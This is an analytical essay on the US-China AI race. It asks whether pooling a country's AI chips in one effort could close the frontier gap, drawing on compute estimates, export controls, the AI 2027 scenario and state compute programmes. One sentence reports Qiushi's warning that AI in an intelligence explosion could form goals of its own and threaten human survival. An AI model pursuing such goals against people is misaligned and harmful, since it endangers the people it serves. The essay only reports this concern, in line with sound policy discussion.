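# Can a concentrated national compute build-up close a frontier AI gap? The logic of an arms race between the United States and China

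## What is a frontier AI gap, and what would it mean to close it with compute?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. As of December 2026, they come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. A frontier AI gap is the distance between the leaders and the followers, either in the capability of their models or in their stocks of the specialised chips used to build and run them. People writing about an "AI race" often switch between these two meanings.

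Chips matter because a government might order a country's chip owners to make their AI chips available to a single developer, whereas it cannot order researchers to have better ideas. In a concentrated build-up, the state leads an effort to direct a large share of the country's AI chips to one developer or one group of developers. The best-known version of the idea comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that China would hold a roughly constant 12% of the world's AI processing power through 2027 while unifying that share into one national effort.

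### From chips to training runs

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a training run, the developer starts with random parameters, feeds the model a piece of text, compares its guess about what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats with more text for weeks or months. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can happen at the same time. AI chips, of which Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common, can do far more of these calculations at once than an ordinary processor. For a large model, thousands of chips share one run and constantly exchange their results.

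A finished model still needs chips, because each answer to a user takes another pass through its parameters, which developers call inference. Developers also use chips for experiments, most of which never become a product. "Compute" means the processing power available for training, experiments and inference, and the final training run may use only a modest part of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. It also reports that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

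The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measure the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second. Because companies use many different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method of dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then China's leading AI chip.

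One more quantity is necessary to get from a building full of chips to a training run. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, for one another or for repairs, so a cluster never reaches its rated speed. Utilisation is the fraction of the theoretical processing power that does useful work, and Dean assumes 40%. The size of a run is then

H100-equivalents × FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

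Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, can serve as an example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for the site, which runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Suppose that Huawei gave all of it to a single run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If utilisation were 25% instead of 40%, the same run would take 144 days. The quality of the software and networking therefore matters as much as the number of chips.

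OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs to train, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, so Horinger alone could probably support a few. But Horinger is small by 2026 standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) found that it has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At equal utilisation, Colossus 2 would finish Horinger's 90-day run in a little over six days.

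The H100-equivalent is a convenient but slightly misleading unit. It measures a chip's rated calculation speed, but not how much memory the chip has, how quickly it can reach that memory or how well it communicates with neighbouring chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that performance in practice may differ. The unit also leaves out electricity use. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's whole fleet needed about 1.1 at the end of 2025.

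### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

The national compute gap is the ratio of all US AI compute to all the compute available to Chinese organisations. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026 by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, puts the gap at about sixfold and estimates that strict enforcement of US chip controls would double it to twelvefold in 2027. Enforcement can change the ratio this quickly because the Chinese total includes smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese firms rent over the internet. Figures for this gap are less precise than they appear. A RAND commentary of spring 2025 gives the United States roughly ten times more compute, but its own chart shows 77% of the world total for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of 6.4.

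A concentrated build-up moves chips around inside a country, so at first it would not narrow the national compute gap. It could narrow the gap between one pooled Chinese effort and the top American lab, meaning the company with the most capable models. That gap is much smaller because American compute is spread over many owners and uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, with the largest fleet, had about 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). For China, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. An effort that commanded nearly nine-tenths of China's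 compute would therefore have matched OpenAI at the end of 2025. The idea appeals because a country with a sixth of another's compute can still be only slightly behind, or even ahead of, that country's largest lab. Whether any government could pool that much compute is a separate question.

RAND explains the difference with an analogy to factories. A manufacturer with one production line can make a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but it will make fewer of them, at a higher unit cost, and have less room to try out new products. On this account, China's shortage of compute restricts how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. It limits the quality of China's best model much less.

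The capability gap concerns that quality. It is the number of months the best Chinese models take to reach a level that the best US models have already reached. The simplest way to measure it is to choose a test score and count the months between the first American model to achieve it and the first Chinese one. The answer depends on the test, and covers only models that outsiders can try. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), Recorded Future estimated a lag of three to six months, largely from public rankings based on head-to-head comparisons, and thought it was shrinking. The most recent number is a forecast by Ahmed (2026), who wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November that the lag may grow to as much as nine months, citing pressure from export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the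 practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

These gaps do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, and at that pace a sixfold national gap equals a little over two years of growth. Chinese models are not that far behind, so something other than total national compute must explain their position, whether that is how Chinese developers allocate their chips, how efficient their methods are, or what they learn from American models.

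### What US export controls cover

China's AI chips are scarce in large part because of US export controls, which require a licence to supply China with advanced chips, the tools for making them or related services. The controls restrict three routes to compute: buying AI chips, buying the equipment to manufacture them, and having a leading foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture Chinese designs. They also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked fast memory that advanced AI chips need. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is a relative of the H100 with more memory, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the same treatment to equivalent and weaker chips. Guidance that BIS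 (2026) issued on 31 May tied the licence requirement to the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent, so a Chinese buyer cannot avoid it by using a foreign address. Until late 2026 a Chinese developer could rent controlled chips in another country's data centres. A rule in force since 19 November now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers, and makes it harder for foundries to treat a chip from an unapproved designer as exempt.

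### The claim, link by link

The argument for closing the gap with compute has three steps. Fear of falling behind leads a government to concentrate its compute, this concentration gives one developer as much compute as a top lab, and that much compute produces models comparable to the top lab's. The argument fails if any step is false, and evidence for one step gives little support to the others.

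An alarmed government may still prefer to leave its chips with the hospitals, factories and internet companies that already use them, rather than concentrate them. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China centre, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Whether concentration makes sense depends largely on how damaging a lag of a few months would be. Goujon and Reynolds regard this as the fundamental question in the American debate too, and they link it to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build more capable AI. A government that is only months behind has reason to take drastic measures if models that build their own successors would give the frontrunner a decisive lead,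 but it has time to let its companies compete if the effects arrive gradually.

Whether China could match a top lab's compute by concentrating its chips is partly a question of arithmetic, and the answer depends on the date chosen for comparison. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that. It has committed to spending some $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. By the time a Chinese effort matched OpenAI's December 2025 fleet, OpenAI's fleet would have grown much larger. It is also uncertain whether chips of several makes, spread across separate sites, would together deliver close to the sum of their rated performance.

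The step from compute to models is the one that popular accounts most often take for granted. Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier although their country has about a sixth of the American compute. This is a reason to suspect that a shortage of chips was only part of what held them back, in which case a large addition to the supply would improve their models less than the ratios suggest. Advocates of the build-up will conclude instead that these developers would draw level if they had a top lab's chips, but the evidence supports that reading no better.

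## Why would fear of falling behind lead a state to concentrate its compute?

A government that fears falling behind in AI can respond in several ways. It can subsidise its chipmakers, train more engineers, copy the leader's models or trust its companies to catch up. To prefer a concentrated build-up to all of these, it needs a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The country with the most capable AI will have a decisive advantage in military and economic power.
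2. Beyond some point, the leader's advantage will become permanent, or at least very hard to reverse.
3. The country behind has few chips, and its private firms have divided them so thinly that none can match the top lab.
4. Therefore the state should pool the chips before the leader reaches that point.

The claims about power and permanence are largely American. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, finds the belief that whoever reaches artificial general intelligence first will win especially common among US policymakers and think tanks. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it, and that a compute advantage compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead. It urges the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers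 and would gain from tighter controls on them. Still, a planner in Beijing who believed the paper would have a reason to hurry, with 2028 as an approximate deadline.

### "China Wakes Up"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a government acts on these premises in mid-2026. They developed it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they warn that "much of this is guesswork".

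As the episode opens, export controls and a lack of government support have left Chinese developers short of chips, and the chips they have are older and harder to work with. DeepCent, a fictional company that stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, does impressive work but is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. China's General Secretary has always preferred factories to software companies, which he views with suspicion. Hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, and he commits to it.

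He nationalises AI research in stages. At first the companies exchange only ideas, because their data centres are busy with earlier work. By the end of the year they also share model weights (the parameters of their trained models) and divide tasks among their sites, so that one campus might train a new model while another produces data for it and a third runs experiments. Eventually the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone, with an enormous data centre and guarded housing for researchers, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Most new chips go there, and the collective can soon use almost half the country's AI compute. Much of the rest runs services such as social-media recommendations or sits in small clusters around the country.

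Even in the story, concentrating compute does not satisfy everyone, and some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips. The intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, but they may manage it only once, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. The leadership therefore has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the zone's computers have no outside connections, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

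OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's compute at this point. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a later defence of the scenario, confirms that China stays three to six months behind through 2028. So in the most famous story of a concentrated build-up, China does not close the gap, even with stolen weights.

American officials in the scenario also consider nationalising OpenBrain. The President holds off after his advisers object that this would destroy the company's ability to keep producing advances. Nobody raises this objection in the Chinese episode, although it applies at least as well there.

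### Why one well-equipped lab might be enough

Pooling compute makes sense only if the best-equipped developer matters more than the national total. Barath Harithas argued that it does in a paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Harithas projected that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but thought it mattered more whether China could gather enough chips for at least one lab to match American capabilities. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 GPUs when Harithas wrote. Harithas judged that China could probably match that already, and could perhaps keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. Harithas compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which a state does not need as many warheads as its rival.

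The comparison with nuclear deterrence is shaky. A small arsenal deters because the damage it can do does not shrink when the other side builds more warheads, but the compute needed to match a frontier model rises whenever the leader trains a larger one. Harithas accepts that by 2030 a single frontier model may require millions of GPUs, and that a patchwork of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer suffice. So even if AI never improves itself, the threshold argument holds only as long as a country's scattered chips add up to one leading cluster.

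How much a merger would add depends on how thinly China's chips are now spread among firms, and estimates differ. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American labs' compute at ten to a hundred times that of their Chinese counterparts. That is well above the national gap, which Harithas puts at threefold in number of chips and Rhodium Group at sixfold in compute, and would mean that division among firms greatly weakens Chinese developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, instead estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and the United States nine times China's total. If those figures are right, the Chinese lab already has a larger share of its country's compute than the American lab does, and much of the concentration has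 happened without the state.

### How self-improvement turns a lead into a deadline

Chinese developers have been some months behind for years, but recursive self-improvement gives them reason to fear that lag more in future. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the speed of its research, as Agent-2 does in the scenario. In the six months the follower needs to reach the same level, the leader does research that would have taken 18 months at the old speed. The follower then accelerates too and is still six months behind, but six months of research now produces three times as much progress. If later models raise the speed again, the same lag will mean a still larger difference in capability.

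This alone does not make a lead permanent, since the follower reaches every level half a year late. The follower faces a deadline if the leader could use its temporary superiority to stop it, for example by disabling the follower's data centres or building weapons the follower cannot counter. The AI Futures Project expects the leading country to gain a decisive military advantage by default, so that the race ends in "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

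Alternatively, a shortage of chips could slow the follower at every stage. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot split all their work into parallel experiments. At that ratio, the follower takes a year to make the progress the leader makes in a little over six months, so it falls nearly six months further behind.

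A large supply of engineers would not make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand, each as productive as the best humans. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If this is even roughly right, automating research would make China's many engineers less valuable and the chips it lacks more valuable, so a government that intended to pool its chips would want to do so before the automation began.

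The two American camps that Rhodium Group describes disagree about whether such a deadline exists. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, may be months away, and that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and others see self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. Both camps have commercial interests in the question. Rhodium itself describes a spectrum: labs have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, while full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near.

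The evidence that AI progress has sped up comes mainly from inside the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This acceleration supports the claim that a six-month lag will matter more, but it does not show whether the leader will ever be able to prevent others from catching up. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) set out the contrary view that AI resembles electricity or cars. On this view, the country that invents such a technology gains less from having the best early version than from building the infrastructure and getting people to use it, and a follower has years to do both.

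### Where the premises are weak

The claim that AI decides national power is most convincing in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have found many of those bugs first, so a lead of a few months may well matter in cybersecurity. In other fields, turning a better model into national power takes more steps. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances are left out of the calculation. A model can design a drone in an afternoon, but a country still needs factories to build ten thousand of them, and China is good at manufacturing.

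The argument that a lead could become permanent has a different weakness, because rivals can learn the leader's methods. The AI Futures Project observes that AI companies learn from one another's published papers, from conversations with released models and from the researchers they hire away, which it gives as the reason the big developers in both countries are within a year of each other. Parrack goes further, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can recover most of it by distillation or theft. A state behind in AI can therefore stay close more easily by these means than by reorganising its whole industry, at least until the leader's security improves. Anthropic's position is also less settled than its talk of a limited period suggests. The same paper warns against the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and concedes that a country with slightly weaker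 models could come out ahead by adopting them faster.

But a state acts on what its leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers that the Chinese do not really believe in self-improvement or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), since otherwise the prospect of American models a year or two ahead would alarm them more. The inference was reasonable, but beliefs may be shifting. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI to close the gap. On 16 November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The blogger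 jacquesthibs (2026), who collected the reactions in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. People who expect this have a motive to compete hard, but little reason to think that everything depends on the next two years.

Defenders of the build-up can reply that even a one-in-ten chance of a permanent American lead might justify drastic measures if such a lead would be a disaster for Beijing. This argument has some force, but Beijing would also have to weigh the downsides of those measures, and the same reasoning favours a less drastic precaution, such as reserving part of each year's new chips for a state project.

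### What a state gives up by pooling

One drawback of concentrating compute is that it leaves less AI available for use. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them. A state that moves chips from ordinary services to one developer's experiments gets a better model but can run fewer virtual employees. If the gains from AI come mostly from factories, hospitals and laboratories using good models widely, this is a bad trade, particularly for a country whose models are only months behind.

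Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a Chinese policy that leans towards wide use of AI. The "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, research, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other AI-controlled machines a target industry. China favours wide use partly out of necessity, because export controls and smaller budgets prevent its companies from competing on sheer compute. Yet Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the decisive moment is a year or two away. Even the national computing grid, which officials presented in July according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), is meant to spread access to chips the way an electricity grid spreads power.

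The other drawback is competition. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces drive China's AI as much as the state does. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and its large rivals followed within days. Companies poach one another's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. An advocate of pooling will see this as waste, and some of it surely is, because price wars use up profits that could have bought chips and rival teams repeat each other's experiments.

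But the rivalry has also produced the methods that let Chinese developers do so much with so little compute. By Brookings' account, DeepSeek devised a cheaper way for a model to decide which parts of a text to attend to, while Moonshot found a way to train a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which take up far less memory. A single national project might have found both, or its director might have backed one and dropped the other. Harithas, who expects China to centralise, notes the danger of concentrating bets in the wrong places and describes an earlier merger that went badly. In 2018 China's Ministry of Science and Technology took over responsibilities from 15 other state organisations. The administrative work overwhelmed it, and in 2023 Beijing moved many of those responsibilities elsewhere.

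Talented people may also dislike being centralised. The AI Futures Project notes that if a government isolates researchers on a secure military base and bans their phones, many of them will quit. The same objection applies to the guarded housing at Tianwan in its own scenario. The early stage of that scenario, in which companies keep their own teams but exchange results and divide up the work, would avoid some of this problem, but it would require firms that now poach each other's staff to share their best ideas.

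## Is either government concentrating compute in one national effort?

As of December 2026, neither government seems to have put a large share of its country's AI chips under one developer. China runs several state compute programmes that could look like the start of such an effort, and the United States has one that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. But a government can spend heavily on data centres without concentrating compute in one effort. Whether it is doing so depends on who owns the chips, who may use them and whether they are used to train frontier models.

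### China's state compute programmes

An order to pool China's chips might well come through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in 2023 to set research priorities across ministries. The commission coordinates other organisations and does not run data centres itself. It publishes little about its work, so outsiders might not hear of such an order for some time.

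The data centres belong to other programmes. In February 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", which places data centres in provinces with cheap land and electricity to serve crowded eastern cities. It began with eight regional hubs and ten clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists the investors. Three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, probably hold the largest stakes. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance have also invested, as have several banks, the appliance maker Midea and Amazon's cloud business. Its uses also vary. One system in Changsha monitors the hygiene of street vendors who sell rice noodles, and a city government in Gansu runs public services on a DeepSeek model. Hanso writes that the project also helps DeepSeek with training, but the evidence is the launch of a finished model on one of the clusters,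 which is inference rather than training.

Much of this capacity goes unused. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34–41% of server racks in use in three of the western clusters. Many western centres store data instead of processing it, and some analysts now call the project "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Distance is part of the problem, because a private line that carries one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the total cost of a task. Some jobs also arrive at centres that have the wrong software or lack the GPUs they need. Empty racks contain no AI chips, so the idle space would not give a national lab a reserve of compute.

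Officials want a national computing network to connect these scattered sites. Peng Cheng Lab, which belongs to a provincial government, leads work with Huawei on one part of it, the China Computing Net, according to the think tank MERICS. The lab's director, Gao Wen, said in July that a shared database already lists about 70% of the country's computing resources and updates in real time, China Daily reported. Over the next five years, the network should start to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first within companies or between firms that cooperate. Moving work freely between providers could be one or two decades away. For now, officials have a register, which they would need if they wanted to requisition chips, but being listed does not oblige an owner to share computing power.

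In June, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a much larger draft plan, under which state telecoms would run most of a new network of data centres and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The US$295 billion excludes spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms, and it was unclear how the network would work alongside their data centres. The plan's broad purpose is to spread AI through health care, transport and city management. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the figure to a press conference in January 2025, where officials projected the same two trillion yuan of investment over five years, so the plan was not a sudden reaction to American progress.

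The site that looks most like a national AI campus is at Wuhu, on a 760-acre island in the Yangtze. An executive at one of its suppliers called the wider project the "Stargate of China", after OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre venture. But Wuhu has four separate owners, Huawei and the three state telecoms. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, explains that the data centres are close to Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing so that people there get quick answers from AI services. Wuhu is therefore mainly for inference. Planners want to use older, remote sites for training and to link them with Huawei's networking technology so that spare compute can be sold. Many chips at those sites sat idle while demand rose sharply elsewhere, because local governments were reluctant to give them up. ByteDance uses all of its chips,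 so Beijing can expect it to resist giving them up even more than local governments did.

The AI Plus programme, which the State Council published in August 2025, is a plan for AI adoption and has no chips of its own. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports targets of 70% integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Cities support AI firms mainly with vouchers that typically pay 30–60% of the cost of renting compute for training. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, and the largest, in Hangzhou, is worth $1.1 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, the Hangzhou voucher would rent about 250 chips for 90 days, a hundredth of the number that trained GPT-4. Vouchers this size help start-ups but make little difference at the frontier, and they spread public money over many firms.

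Together these programmes give the Chinese state a large role in building compute but a small one in frontier training. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. China's compute is also fragmented. *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, puts cloud utilisation at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, and attributes the difference to Chinese state enterprises and agencies having long kept their own machines on site. The new five-year plan gives Beijing more control over where data centres go, which should reduce the waste, but it does not change who owns the existing chips.

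### Does Beijing want general AI or useful AI?

The programmes might still be the groundwork for something more concentrated, depending partly on what the leadership wants. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, draws on a series of official documents to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now a top priority in Party planning. The national AI plan of 2017 already included theories of general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new AGI institute, and in 2023 the city published measures that combined AGI research with pooling compute across several clouds. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. On this reading, Beijing is pursuing both wide use of AI and frontier research, which support each other, rather than choosing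 the first over the second.

Chan's testimony to Congress, which said China puts wide use ahead of AGI, rests mostly on what China does. Chinese companies work on efficiency, give their models away to win users and put AI into robots, cars and phones, and the national programmes reward them for it. Chan finds one "Manhattan Project-like" effort in China, but its purpose is to make chips. Huawei coordinates a network of foundries and equipment makers to try to build a supply chain that US controls cannot cut. So Beijing is able and willing to concentrate a national effort when it sees a bottleneck, but so far it has chosen to concentrate on producing chips rather than allocating them.

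Both cases are weaker than they look. Johnson's depends on how one reads "general", because the Chinese phrase that translators render as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The industry ministry's 2025 instruction to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" fits the plainer meaning better. Johnson concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term, and takes the ambition as implied. Chan infers officials' aims from their behaviour, but acknowledges in the testimony that a shortage of chips partly explains it. If chips became plentiful, the same officials might show more interest in the frontier. American Affairs argues that the central government has not settled on one approach and is letting several run at once. That view fits the mixture of programmes best, and it means that Beijing's course could change quickly.

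Johnson may well be right about Beijing's ambition to develop AGI, but that would not mean Beijing intends to pool compute, since a government can have that ambition and still expect competing firms to fulfil it. In the system Johnson describes, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products at scale.

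### Rationed chips and rival labs

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had begun to license for sale to China in January, was the clearest test of its priorities in the second half of 2026. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that the companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run inference on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

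Here the state is allocating chips in a way that favours frontier training, which supports Johnson's reading. But officials divided the chips among rivals. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 by August, according to Moon (2026), *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so each delivery equalled about 0.6% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. A single lab with 200,000 H200s would have had a little over half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024. The companies' US licences cover up to 100,000 chips each, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of those chips must stay outside mainland China, which would be an odd requirement if China meant to gather its chips in one place.

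No merger of the leading Chinese labs, and no order for them to share chips, seems to have become public in the second half of 2026. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a government could begin with a quiet instruction to two or three companies. The nearest thing to a public call for unity was an article in the state newspaper Global Times, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), which praised the launch of a SenseTime model in November. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to run the model by the day of its release. Such cooperation makes domestic chips easier to use and might later make it more practical to combine different makers' chips in one cluster, but each firm keeps its own hardware.

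The labs are still competing with each other. DeepSeek announced in May that it would permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%, and Lin expects its competitors to cut their prices too. The provinces are also competing. Anhui, where the "Stargate of China" is located in the city of Wuhu, has an AI plan that justifies its investments by competition with other regions and does not cite national security or instructions from Beijing.

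Chinese labs do share some of their work without the state's help. They publish many of their models' weights with detailed technical reports, which rivals use. Chan notes that Z.ai, among others, adopted DeepSeek's more efficient attention method. Lab leaders at the World AI Conference in July reported no government pressure to stop publishing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although the press had reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Open publication spreads good ideas quickly, as a merger would, but it doesn't give a lab more chips for a single training run.

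### American concentration without nationalisation

The most explicit official proposal for a national project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The government owned the original Manhattan Project's plants, even where companies ran them. The commission proposed a looser arrangement, with long-term contracts and funding for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in the system that ranks defence orders. Congress has not set up such a programme.

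The White House borrowed the comparison a year later, when President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one platform, for use by partner companies and scientists working on problems such as fusion and new materials. The department had already announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice equals roughly 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The Genesis Mission does pool public compute in a national effort, but it does so for scientific research, and the top AI labs keep their own chips.

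Private money has concentrated far more compute. In April Chan put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and by June Trivium China put the figure for the big American cloud companies at $760 billion. OpenAI built a fleet nearly as large as all of China's by signing contracts with companies that expected to profit, without officials having to reallocate anyone's chips. American Affairs notes that private capital and local permits largely determine where American data centres go, and that the United States has no national system for directing computing work to them.

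The government can still put pressure on a lab. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by forecasters who had contributed to the scenario's timelines, describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. It later threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its models. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California has since ruled against the designation, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A president might use the same act to direct chips to one lab, but the Pentagon wanted control over how it could use a model. When it did not get that control, it pushed a top lab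 out of government work, which is nearly the opposite of building a national project around that lab.

### *AI 2027* against events in China

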